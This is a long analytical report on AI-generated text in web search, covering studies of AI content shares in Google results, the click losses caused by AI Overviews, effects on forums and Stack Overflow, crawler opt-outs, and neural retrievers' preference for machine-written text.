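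Mostly AI-written articles made up a slightly larger share of answer engines' citations than of Google's results. Of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, Graphite classified 18% as mostly AI text, based on a much smaller set of questions, 100 in each of ten categories.

Graphite and Ahrefs both earn money from people who want to rank higher, but they drew opposite lessons for their customers. Graphite's summary tells companies that AI content does not perform in search, while Law tells marketers not to be afraid of it. That they report similar patterns anyway is mildly reassuring. (Neither study covers Google Discover, the company's personalized feed.)

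### Why the shares cannot be subtracted

AI text makes up 50% of new articles and 14% of ranking articles, but these figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Google filters out most AI text.

| Study | Pages | What counts as AI | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | Pangram v3 | About 35% |
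| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages of all ages, July 2026 | Score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages from after ChatGPT's release | Score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI text | Average of three | 50% |
| Graphite | Articles in Google results, June 2025 | Over half AI text | Surfer | 14% |
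| Law | Top three Google results, June 2026 | At least 80% AI text | Ahrefs | 9% |

The threshold for counting a page as AI text can alone reverse the conclusion. In Law's sample of top-three results, 5% of pages are entirely AI text, 9% are at least 80% AI, 18% are at least half AI, and 45% are at least a fifth AI. Someone could compare the 45% with the 35% for new websites and claim that Google favors AI text, or use the 5% and claim that Google removes nearly all of it.

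The age of the ranking pages matters at least as much. Pages published before ChatGPT contain almost no AI text, and many of them still rank. Suppose that 28% of the articles in Google's results are new. A search engine that ignored quality would then show AI text in half of those, or 14% of the total, which is the share Graphite found. The true proportion of new articles could be higher, in which case Google is filtering, but neither Graphite nor Law sorted the ranking pages by age.

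Even one company's figures are hard to compare over time. Graphite's earlier study, *AI Content & Search*, found that 12% of ranking pages in 2024 were more than half AI text, and Graphite's figure for a year later was 14%. But Graphite changed detectors in between, and the earlier study discarded about 40% of the pages because the detector's results were unclear.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems because the same detector and threshold apply to both groups. The comparisons of this kind are the indexing gap, the small slope from first place to tenth, the gap in impressions and Graphite's matched pairs. They all show differences in the same direction, and most are modest.

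We can also put these figures into the incentive model, where $k$ is how many times likelier the ranking system is to pick a first-hand account than any one AI page. A two- or threefold gap in impressions suggests a $k$ of about 3 for an average human page against an average AI page. If an AI page costs two cents and a place is worth $20, the model gives the human page a 0.3% chance of winning the place. Yet more than half of the pages in the top three results have little or no AI text. Either publishers have not flooded most searches as the model assumes, or content-farm pages do far worse than the average AI page in Law's sample, which presumably includes the work of many ordinary businesses.

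### Earning before the filter catches up

Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* describes a test of such farm pages by SE Ranking, another seller of search tools. SE Ranking bought 20 new domains and put 100 unedited AI articles on each, all answering "how-to" questions with little competition. Google indexed 71% of the pages within 36 days, and about 28% ranked in the top 100 in the first month. After three months, only 3% did.

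Over 16 months, the 2,000 articles drew 1,381 clicks. At the earlier example's prices of one cent per visit and two cents per page, the sites would have earned $13.81 from text that cost $40. If the text were ten times cheaper, they would have made a profit of almost $10, before paying for 20 domain names. This is good evidence for Google's side because it suggests that a farm on new sites can fail to make a profit even when the writing costs very little.

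But the experiment had no comparison group. SE Ranking did not put 2,000 human-written articles on equally new domains, so nobody can tell how much of the collapse was due to AI text and how much to the sites' lack of links and history. Some later results also fit poorly with the view that Google steadily filters out such pages. After Google's August 2025 spam update, the share of the experiment's pages ranking in the top 100 rose to 20%. When SE Ranking added new AI articles to eight of the sites in March 2026, impressions increased, mostly for the old articles. One site's impressions rose from 458 in February to 7,750 in March.

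The main reply to Google is that a publisher can profit from a site that doesn't last. Suppose the site from the earlier example, which costs $50 to set up and $20 to fill with 1,000 pages, climbs steadily to 10,000 visits a month by the sixth month. At one cent per visit, it earns $75 in the first three months and $300 in the first six. If Google removes it from the results after three months, the publisher's profit is $5. After six months, the profit is $230, enough to set up and fill three more sites. Because traffic is still growing, doubling the delay quadruples the income, so how quickly a filter acts can matter more than how severe its penalty is.

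Lakhani, writing for an affiliate-marketing site, describes a marketer who published thousands of pages across three sites within a few hours. The pages targeted people who were about to buy something, and each site drew around 200 clicks in the first couple of months. Then a December spam update cut their clicks to zero, and the sites never recovered. At a cent per click, the three sites would have earned about $6 in total, though a click from someone about to buy can be worth far more.

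Ray has followed a larger and more respectable group of more than 220 sites publicly named as customers of AI writing services, either by the services or by the sites themselves. By May 2026, 54% had lost at least 30% of their peak search traffic, 39% had lost at least half and 22% had lost at least three-quarters. The typical site added pages quickly for six to twelve months. Its traffic peaked within about three to six months of the peak in its page count, and it lost most of the gain within the following year. A publisher on this timeline can have many months of extra visitors before traffic falls.

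These percentages probably overstate what Google did. Any site whose traffic fluctuates will look worse when measured from its peak, and services tend to publish success stories while a customer is doing well. Ray had no comparison group of similar sites that avoided AI, and search traffic was changing for other reasons, including the spread of AI answers. The data are outside estimates rather than the sites' own records. Ray, who makes a living helping companies recover from Google's updates, says they show a correlation but don't prove any tool caused a loss.

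At least 40 sites began to decline around January 20, 2026, some by as much as 95% over the next few months. Many had published lists of the best products in their field that ranked their own first. Google confirmed no update that month, but so many similar sites falling at once is less likely to be ordinary fluctuation and suggests that Google changed something.

In Law's data, by contrast, impressions for pages with a lot of AI text stayed fairly stable through two periods between June 2025 and June 2026. Two differences between the samples may explain this. Law followed pages that were still online, while many of the companies Ray followed had since deleted or redirected theirs. Ray also chose customers of services that produce AI content in volume, while Law's sample includes any page with a high AI score. If Google mostly acts against sites that publish in bulk, both results make sense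 and fit its stated policy.

The threat of losing traffic matters most to a company that already has it. Many of the sites Ray followed belonged to real businesses, and several ended up with less traffic than before they started. SE Ranking's new sites had nothing to lose, but they also got very few visitors. This is probably the best case for Google's view that only publishers with a reputation they want to protect can rank well for long.

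Publishers have tried to get around this by using reputations that other sites built. Some buy a lapsed domain that still has its old links, and others place their pages on an established site. Google has rules against both, which PPC Land dates to 2024.

Even if each spammer profits only briefly, the share of AI text in search results can stay the same if new sites replace the old ones. Law's figures for June 2026 already include sites that were ranking well only for a few months. Pages that were at least 80% AI text made up around a tenth of the top ten results, and pages that were more than half AI text made up around a fifth. AI text is far from dominating the results, but someone who searches a dozen times a day will still see such pages daily.

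### What the filter does to first-hand accounts

None of these studies counts first-hand accounts. A detector sorts pages by style, and a human-written page can still be advice from someone who has never had the operation. If a page written by a clinic's marketing staff pushes the patient's thread off the first page of results, the studies count the clinic's page as human-written.

Graphite's breakdown by subject weakly suggests that AI text is less common where firsthand experience matters. Articles that were almost entirely AI text were rarest in food, news and travel, at 4.5% to 6.5%, and most common in productivity, at 14.1%. Recipes, news reports and hotel reviews all benefit from an author who was there. But these subjects also have many large, old sites, whose links and history could produce the same pattern.

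More direct evidence suggests that filters can push out the people they should protect. Ray reports that the 2023 and 2024 updates caused significant losses for many small publishers, including some who wrote original material but over-optimized it for search engines. Many sites hit by the Helpful Content Update have still not recovered, despite their owners' great efforts. An independent reviewer who tested five washing machines and then followed the usual advice about headings and keywords could be among those affected.

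The filtering seen in the SE Ranking test might also exclude patients' own accounts. Search Engine Land blames the collapse on missing links, the lack of named authors with credentials, and content that resembled what was already there. A patient's new blog lacks links and credentials too, so it would have to succeed on its content. Health was one of the subjects where Google was strictest. After 16 months, it had only 14 of the 100 health pages in its index, compared with 67% of pages overall. That caution protects readers from invented medical advice, but the test doesn't show that a real diary on a new site would have done better.

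Anyone can read the advice to writers in Google's May 2026 guide, including people who want to fake first-hand experience. A first-hand review stands out from a summary because it contains details the summary lacks, but a language model can make up such details. Law lists the absence of first-person experience among the usual weaknesses of AI pages, and a publisher can fix that much more cheaply by inventing a patient's account than by finding a real patient. The lists of "best" products that Ray describes already come close to invention, since they generally offer no real evidence that the company tried its competitors' products.

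A filter that works well against generic guides gives publishers a reason to fake first-hand accounts instead. Google can use its rules against bulk content to demote a site that carries a thousand invented recovery stories, but the stories are much harder to spot if a publisher spreads them over a thousand established forums under different names.

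## The case that lost readers do more harm to first-hand writing than AI text does

Suppose Google could filter out every invented recovery story. A search for hernia recovery would then return only pages by people who had had the operation. But above those pages there might still be a paragraph that Google's own model had generated from the best of them, covering when most patients walk, how long the swelling lasts and when they can lift things again. A searcher who learns enough from that paragraph closes the tab, so the patient whose diary supplied the detail about swelling gets no visit, thanks or follow-up question.

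On the third view, losing readers harms first-hand writing more than spam does, because an answer engine can use a first-hand account and leave its author without the replies, standing or income that made it worth writing.

Answer engines work by retrieving accounts and summarizing them. (They sometimes retrieve AI text too, which is a separate problem.) The argument is that these summaries lead fewer people to click through to the originals, so authors get less in return and fewer people write new accounts. There is good evidence on clicks, including a randomized experiment, but much weaker evidence that people stop writing as a result.

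### What AI Overviews do to clicks

Google made AI Overviews part of ordinary search in the United States in May 2024. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found them on 18% of the searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 5,000 real users' queries through Google in December 2025 and got an overview for 51.5%. Complex questions taken from Reddit produced an overview 94.6% of the time, compared with 17.4% for shoppers' keyword searches. So someone who asks which of two washing machines lasts longer will probably get an overview first, while someone who types in a machine's name will probably see ordinary results.

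In the Pew study, people clicked on a search result on 15% of pages without an overview and 8% of pages with one. In about 1% of visits to pages with an overview, they clicked on a source it cited. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. The difference in clicks remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits. These controls matter because Google tends to show overviews for questions, and people may click less after asking a question even without an overview. However, the searches took place in March, and the team collected the result pages again in April to see which had overviews, so some pages may have looked different to the person searching.

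Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoid both problems by randomizing. They recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 of them, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest used AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory because so many people dropped out or found a way around it. More than 95% of people in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

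On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people who couldn't. The share of searches that ended without any such click rose from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Overviews appeared on 42% of searches, so the loss of clicks across all searches is about 16%.

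Marketing firms report larger losses. Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), a press release, compares December 2023 with December 2025 across 300,000 search terms and puts the fall in clicks for the top result at 58%. Much of the gap between 58% and 38% comes from what each figure measures. In the experiment, the first ordinary result got 0.23 clicks per search when the extension had removed the overview and 0.12 when the overview sat above it, a loss of 48%. Lower results lost fewer clicks. Search also changed in other ways during the two years the Ahrefs estimate covers, and the half of its sample with overviews consists of searches Google judged suitable for a summary.

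The decline may have stopped for now. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), a marketing agency's analysis of 53 brands, shows the click rate on searches with AI overviews falling from 3.2% in January 2025 to 1.3% that December, then recovering to 2.4% by February 2026. Two months of recovery is too little to establish a trend, and a lower click rate does not always mean fewer clicks. In October 2025 the rate for brands that overviews cited fell by half, but their clicks held steady at about 400,000 because they appeared in twice as many results. Their clicks fell by a quarter the following month.

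Google disputes that any of this hurts publishers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes Google's position that overviews make searching easier, which may lead people to search more, and that the links inside them send readers to helpful pages. Google has also said that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. In an article about their experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that people with overviews searched no more often than people without them, stayed no longer on the pages they opened, were no less likely to leave at once, and rated their searches no better. The two-week experiment was too short to rule out a slow growth in searching, but long enough to make the claim about quality doubtful.

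The effect on an individual site can be much smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared search traffic to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly live where Google hadn't yet introduced overviews. The English articles lost about 5% of their search traffic, or roughly 100 million visits a month. (Other papers cite 15%, from an earlier version of the study.) About 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. If they accounted for the whole loss, their visits fell by 12% to 14%, far below 38%. But the count includes visits from the many searches that showed no overview.

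### Readers that answer engines send

The main objection is that a summary can also send readers to the sources it cites. Someone who would never have found a small forum for hernia patients might see it cited in a summary and go there to ask a question.

*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compared Reddit communities that Google's AI Overviews could cite with adult communities, which Google lists in ordinary results but bars from overviews. The study followed about 105,000 communities from January 2024 to July 2025. After Google extended overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the communities that overviews could cite rose by 12% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by a similar amount. The gain was 56% in communities with 239 to 2,080 subscribers and 10% in the largest.

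The gain was also more than twice as large in communities that Zhang and colleagues class as experience-based. This seems to be the best evidence against the third view, because it suggests that people read a summary of other people's experiences and then look for the people themselves. But the classification doesn't match first-hand accounts very well. A language model labeled a community experience-based if readers needed the comments and interaction to get most of its value. A community full of long recovery diaries might not qualify, because a reader could learn from them without talking to anyone. Adult communities are also an odd comparison for support groups. By the team's own test, the result for comments would lose statistical significance if the two kinds of community had drifted apart after August 2024 by more than 30% of their largest earlier divergence.

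AI Mode lets people ask follow-up questions on Google itself. After its worldwide release in August 2025, the extra benefit to experience-based communities vanished for comments and fell by 59% for the number of people commenting. Adding up the study's separate effects shows that overviews had brought these communities about 17 extra comments a day on average, and that fewer than five remained by the end of 2025. If that pattern lasts, overviews will lead people to these communities only while the summaries leave them with questions, because people who can ask a model a follow-up question, such as what to expect in the second week, have less reason to ask a patient.

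Reddit is also a favorable case because it has a licensing deal with Google and, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note, overviews cite it more than almost any other site. Personal bloggers have neither advantage. Some of Reddit's gain may even come from taking readers away from other writers, since the Columbia Journalism Review reports that Google sometimes ranks Reddit threads above the original source of the material they discuss.

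The evidence on small sites in general is mixed. Grossman and colleagues found that overviews cite popular websites less often than ordinary results do, and that the two lists share only 18% of their sources on average, which gives obscure pages a chance to appear. But citations bring few readers. Links inside overviews drew about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. Zhang and colleagues summarize two studies of people who started using chatbots. One found that smaller websites accounted for most of the drop in browsing, while the other found that people visited a wider range of sites.

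*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports on a test on the Washington Post's site with 37,561 readers, some of whom saw an AI answer with links to up to five articles above their search results. It concludes that the answers spread readers' attention over more varied material. However, the Post owned both the answer and the articles, so it had a strong incentive to keep readers moving between them. A search engine that sells advertising on its own pages has less incentive to send readers to other sites.

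### Whether people stop writing

Even a large loss of readers may not stop people from writing. Suppose a patient values the half hour it takes to write her diary at $10. She gets $4 worth of satisfaction from writing it and five cents' worth from each reader. With 200 readers, she comes out $4 ahead. If an AI answer keeps 38% of them away, she is still 20 cents ahead and writes. If it keeps 58% away, she would lose $1.80, so she doesn't write. But if the satisfaction of writing were worth $8 to her, she would write in either case. Click studies don't measure any of these values, so they can't establish that losing readers makes people stop writing.

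Research on Wikipedia hints that volunteers may go on writing for some time after readers leave. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's summary of work by Lyu and colleagues, popular articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers after its launch than other articles did, but the evidence that people also edited them less was weaker. Wikipedia's editors, though, compile facts from published sources rather than write from first-hand experience.

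The best-known decline is at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found that activity there fell by 25% relative to other websites, according to *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026). The drop came within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more than a year before AI Overviews, so search traffic lost to overviews can't explain it. The simpler explanation is that programmers began asking ChatGPT instead of one another. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), which reviews the earlier studies, reports that the losses came mostly from newer users while experienced contributors stayed. A shortage of people asking questions explains this pattern better than a loss of reward for answering them.

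The kinds of questions that disappeared also point that way. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade a sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Over five years, from before ChatGPT to three years after its release, the share of basic questions fell from a third to 7%, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined most on subjects where the site already held plenty of material for a model to learn from. These are shares of a shrinking total, so they don't show that people now ask more advanced questions. If the total fell by more than 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too.

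A programmer who wants to know how to sort a list needs a correct answer and doesn't care who gives it. A model can also tell a patient when they can drive after a hernia repair. But many of the questions that produce first-hand accounts, such as "Was anyone else frightened on the third night?", need an answer from someone who has been through it.

Ibrahim and Zaki sorted Reddit communities by roughly this difference. One group had 26 communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law, medicine and personal finance. The other had 29 where people mostly want to hear from another person, such as those for grief and divorce. The researchers compared each group's monthly posts with those of 90 hobby communities, before and after ChatGPT's release. To see how much posting in such groups diverges anyway, they repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates.

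Posts in the advice communities rose by 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. In 2024 and 2025, when far more people used AI, posts were up by 24%, though by then Reddit also had its deal with Google and AI Overviews were sending it readers. AI-written posts don't explain the lack of a decline, because their share seems to have grown only two or three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. The same check on replies found no extra growth in the advice communities, but the detectors missed much of the reply-length text that some models write.

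The result for grief, divorce and similar communities is harder to interpret. Posts there fell by about 2% relative to the hobby groups, too little to distinguish from no change, but in the years before ChatGPT they had been gaining about 11% a year on average. The drop from that average is weak evidence of a loss, because the comparison had come out much lower at some earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have been the cause.

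Ibrahim and Zaki also show how easy it is to mistake an existing decline for an effect of ChatGPT. Communities for idle curiosity, where people ask for explanations or help identifying an object, lost 18% of their posts after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years.

This is the strongest evidence against mass withdrawal, but it comes from communities where withdrawal is least likely. Every community in the study was at least five years old when ChatGPT appeared and had at least 100 posts in a typical month. People there get replies from regular members whether or not Google sends anyone, while a blogger who depends on search has no such members. Post counts also can't show whether people still describe what happened to them. If a patient now asks a chatbot about her swelling and posts only about insurance, the community loses her account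 of her first week without any change in the post count.

Zhang and colleagues' study of Reddit has a similar gap. It found more comments after AI Overviews arrived but no clear change in the number of new posts. Comments can be first-hand accounts ("mine took three weeks"), but many are jokes, thanks or arguments.

### Attempts to restore the reward

If answer engines take income from websites, their developers could pay some of it back through licenses. Google has licensed Reddit's content since February 2024, and OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow the same year. Agarwal and Sen point out that large publishers can negotiate licenses while small ones lack the bargaining power, so money and visibility could stay with companies that already have plenty. The payment also goes to the company that signs the license. The patient who posted about her operation on Reddit wasn't writing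 for money, and paying Reddit doesn't get her a reply.

Under other proposals, an AI company would pay each time its software fetches a page or an answer cites one. The payments needed to replace lost advertising revenue look small. An overview reduces total clicks to the sites on a results page by 0.23 per search, so at the earlier example's one cent per visit, about a quarter of a cent per search would be enough. That could matter to a reviewer who buys five washing machines to test, if enough people search. But Agarwal and Sen argue that a visit is worth more to a publisher than the revenue from one page view, because some visitors come back or subscribe.

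Websites can also refuse crawlers, the automated programs that read their pages. They usually do this in a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may read the site. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, lets its customers set these rules from a control panel. Its plans for 2026 ran into difficulty because some companies use the same crawler to list pages in search and to collect text for training AI.

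In July, Cloudflare announced settings that sorted crawlers into search, agent and training uses. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* that from September 15 the defaults could have blocked Google's main crawler on sites that refused training. A site that lost that crawler would risk disappearing from Google's results, which would hurt most small publishers more than any AI Overview does. Rijo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that by late August, ad-funded domains were refusing AI training by default.

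By September 15, Cloudflare had dropped its plan to block Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced a setting that lets a site refuse training and stay in search, under an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Google and Apple already honor the refusal (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*), and Microsoft plans for Bing to do so in early 2027. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, and under 1% block search crawlers (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*).

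Refusing to let AI companies train on a diary does little to prevent the loss of readers, because an answer engine can retrieve the page when someone searches and summarize it without having trained on it. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews can still draw on sites that block Google's AI crawler, although they cite those sites less often. A site that blocks the crawler might therefore lose its citation while the overview still answers the question from other pages. Even if Google let sites opt out of overviews completely, a patient who did so would gain little unless most other patients did too.

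Changing the results page might do more. Agarwal and Sen suggest making the links to sources much more prominent. In their experiment, overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the very top, as more than 80% of them did. When Google placed one lower down, people clicked on ordinary results about 0.7 times per search whether or not the extension had removed it. But Google chose which searches got the lower placement, so they may have been ones where people wanted to visit a website anyway. Google could easily settle this by randomly varying where the same overview appears on the page.

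## Whether ranking models prefer machine-written text in controlled tests

An answer engine can summarize a patient's diary only if its retriever selects the diary first, and a search engine can rank only the texts its retriever selects. Many retrievers are now neural networks that compare the meaning of texts instead of counting shared words. In several experiments, such retrievers have ranked AI text above human text that says the same thing. If the retrievers in real search engines do this too, first-hand accounts are at a disadvantage regardless of how much spammers spend or whether readers stop clicking.

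### The rewrite test

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) named this tendency source bias and introduced the test that most later work uses. The researchers took 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages, all written by humans, and had Meta's language model Llama 2 rewrite each one with the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". They pooled the originals and rewrites, ran test queries with known answers, and checked which version of the right text ranked higher. If style made no difference, each version would rank higher about half the time.

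The comparison is fair only if the rewrite answers the query as well as the original. To check this, members of the team and their coworkers compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was the rewrite. The majority judged the two texts equally relevant in every pair of abstracts and in 98% of the Wikipedia pairs.

The neural retriever ANCE ranked the rewritten version of a relevant abstract first for 24.7% of queries and the original first for 15.3%. When ANCE searched only the originals, it ranked a relevant one first for 38.7% of queries, so the rewrites mostly displaced originals that would otherwise have ranked first. The other three neural retrievers in the study also favored the rewrites on both collections.

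BM25, a much older method that matches words, instead put the original abstract first more often, for 26.7% of queries compared with 21.0% for the rewrite. But many search systems use a fast method like BM25 only to collect candidates, then re-rank them with a neural model. When Dai and colleagues used one such model, monoT5, to re-rank BM25's top 100 results, the rewrites came first for 39.7% of queries and the originals for 19.7%.

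### Shared design or predictable wording

Dai and colleagues suspected that neural retrievers rank AI text higher because they share a design with language models. Both use the Transformer architecture and start with similar training, so a language model's text may suit a retriever unusually well. The team found that AI rewrites concentrate on fewer topics than the originals and use words that are easier to predict for BERT, the language model that many retrievers are built on. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither tests it, because the team didn't compare retrievers with different architectures.

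Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, narrowed the explanation down to predictable wording. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives word $i$. If it gives every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and at one in twenty it is 20. Language models tend to generate likely words, so their own text has low perplexity.

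The team had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. Lower temperatures produced lower perplexity, and ANCE gave those versions higher relevance scores. The correlation between the average perplexity and average relevance score at each temperature was below −0.8 in all three collections.

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the bias. A retriever usually starts out as a language model, and under simplifying assumptions, the adjustments that improve its retrieval partly align with those that improve its word prediction. This implies that better retrievers should be more biased. *Cocktail* (2024), a benchmark that pairs human passages with AI versions, found this trade-off between retrieval performance and bias in over 1,000 experiments.

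To isolate the effect of perplexity, the team used a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second estimates how the relevance score changes with the predicted perplexity. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, and the team calls it relatively weak. The method assumes that AI authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If AI rewrites differ in some other way that a retriever responds to, the regression attributes the effect of that difference to perplexity too.

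Causal Diagnosis and Correction, a proposed remedy, estimates the effect of perplexity from a small set of examples and removes it from each document's score at search time. It needs no retraining, but it corrects only the part of the bias that perplexity captures.

### What retrievers learn from relevance labels

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* that earlier studies mostly tested retrievers trained in one way. Developers give the retriever a query, a passage that a person marked as relevant, and some other passages, then adjust it until the marked passage scores highest. The examples usually come from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with search queries.

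The team tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets from Cocktail. Five had this relevance training, five were general-purpose embedding models trained on many kinds of data, and three had learned only from unlabeled text.

To measure the bias, the team looked at who wrote the top five results, whether or not those results were relevant. Each rank $i$ has a weight of $1/\log_2(1+i)$, so higher places count for more. The weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. The score is

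$$\Delta\text{NDSR@5} = \frac{\text{weight of human text's ranks} - \text{weight of AI text's ranks}}{\text{total weight}}$$

Suppose AI text is at ranks 1, 3 and 4, and human text is at ranks 2 and 5. The weights add up to 1.93 for the AI text and 1.02 for the human text, so the score is (1.02 − 1.93) / 2.95, or about −0.31. A score of −1 means all five results are AI text, and +1 means people wrote all five. At −0.10, AI text has 55% of the total weight.

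The measure comes from *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), an earlier paper by much the same team (Huang, Chen and colleagues), which explains why the older method can mislead. In its example, human text fills six of the top ten places, including the first two. But nobody has judged whether those two are relevant, so a score that counts only results judged relevant favors AI text by 0.93 to 0.68.

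With the new measure, the five relevance-trained retrievers favored AI text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, although nine of the results were not statistically significant. The other retrievers showed no common pattern. Among the general-purpose models, GTE favored AI text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE favored human text on 12. Architecture alone can't easily explain these differences, because all of these models are neural retrievers.

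Huang and colleagues then took the three retrievers that had learned from unlabeled text and trained them on MS MARCO's labels. The score of one of them, Contriever, fell from +0.280 to +0.012 on the MS MARCO dataset, which means human text's share of the weighted places fell from 64% to about 51%. The training removed a strong preference for human text there without creating one for AI text. The score also fell on ten of the other datasets, to as low as −0.282. It rose on three, because Contriever had favored AI text more strongly on those before the training. Relevance training seems to move different retrievers toward a similar, usually mild, preference for AI text.

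Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, independently reached much the same conclusion. They measured the gap in scores between human and AI text as a percentage of the average score. On the scientific abstracts, Contriever's gap went from 19.9% in favor of human text to 25.5% in favor of AI text after training on MS MARCO. Training on smaller collections had inconsistent effects, but training on AI-written passages produced a strong preference for AI text. As AI text spreads, developers who train retrievers on recent web pages might therefore accidentally strengthen the bias.

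Labels from human annotators can teach a retriever to favor AI text, even if none was in its training data. Huang and colleagues found that the passages annotators had marked as relevant in MS MARCO had lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to recognize the style of marked passages will also give AI text higher scores.

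The team found the same overlap inside the retrievers, which represent each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that can serve as the coordinates of a point. The average step from an unmarked passage to a marked one pointed in a similar direction to the average step from a human passage to its AI rewrite. The two directions were more alike than random directions would be.

Predictable wording alone explains very little of this. Over 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score ranged from −0.033 to −0.021, depending on the retriever. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in scores that perplexity accounts for, which is at most about 0.1%. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders and found that it agreed with relevance barely more often than chance.

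These results are consistent with the −0.8 that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues averaged over many versions of the same documents, which removes nearly all the differences in content, while the 57.6 million pairs include every difference between documents. A small, steady effect of wording can produce both results, because it could decide which of two nearly identical passages ranks higher but make almost no difference when the passages say different things.

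### Two remedies

If retrievers learn the style of marked passages, developers can choose training examples where style doesn't help. For a query about driving after a hernia repair, a developer can contrast the marked passage with unmarked passages on hernia repair, which teaches the retriever fine distinctions but also exposes it to the difference in style. The developer can instead use passages that annotators marked for unrelated queries, such as one about the capital of Peru. All the passages then have the style of marked passages and differ only in subject.

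Huang and colleagues trained retrievers with the usual mixture of examples and got an average score of −0.097. When they used only passages marked for other queries, the average score was −0.023, but the retriever became worse at finding relevant passages, so a search company might not accept the tradeoff.

Their other remedy works on a finished retriever. They calculate the average step from human to AI text, shorten it to a length of 1 and call it $n$. Then they change each passage's embedding $v$ to

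$$v' = v - (v \cdot n)\,n$$

The product $v \cdot n$ is how far the passage lies in the AI direction, and subtracting it removes that component. The same correction applies to every passage, so nobody has to know which ones are AI text. On five datasets, it cut ANCE's average bias from −0.093 to −0.009, but it cut the average bias of another retriever, TAS-B, only from −0.150 to −0.098. The direction came from about 1,100 pairs of passages in other datasets. The correction still reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests with rewrites from a newer model.

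So source bias seems to depend on particular training data, and developers can reduce it, with some trade-offs. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor rather than the only cause, because changing the training examples also changes their difficulty.

### Tests without a preference for AI text

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found no such bias. The three Google DeepMind researchers took 4,000 pairs of queries and MS MARCO passages. They had one version of Gemini, Google's language model, rewrite the passages using Dai and colleagues' instruction. A more capable version then rated each passage's relevance, and it gave slightly more low ratings to the rewrites than to the originals. When the team substituted rewrites into ideal rankings for two sets of queries, the ranking score fell from 0.883 to 0.868 for one set and rose from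 0.818 to 0.825 for the other. Neither change was significant.

Balog and colleagues also tested RankT5, a re-ranker trained for relevance. Most of its scores barely changed when a rewrite replaced the original, and the few that changed more rose about as often as they fell. This conflicts with the strong bias that Dai and colleagues found in monoT5. The two studies used different rewriting models and different texts, and either difference could explain the conflict. Balog and colleagues call their study preliminary. It covers one judge and one re-ranker but no first-stage retrievers, which provide most of the evidence for source bias.

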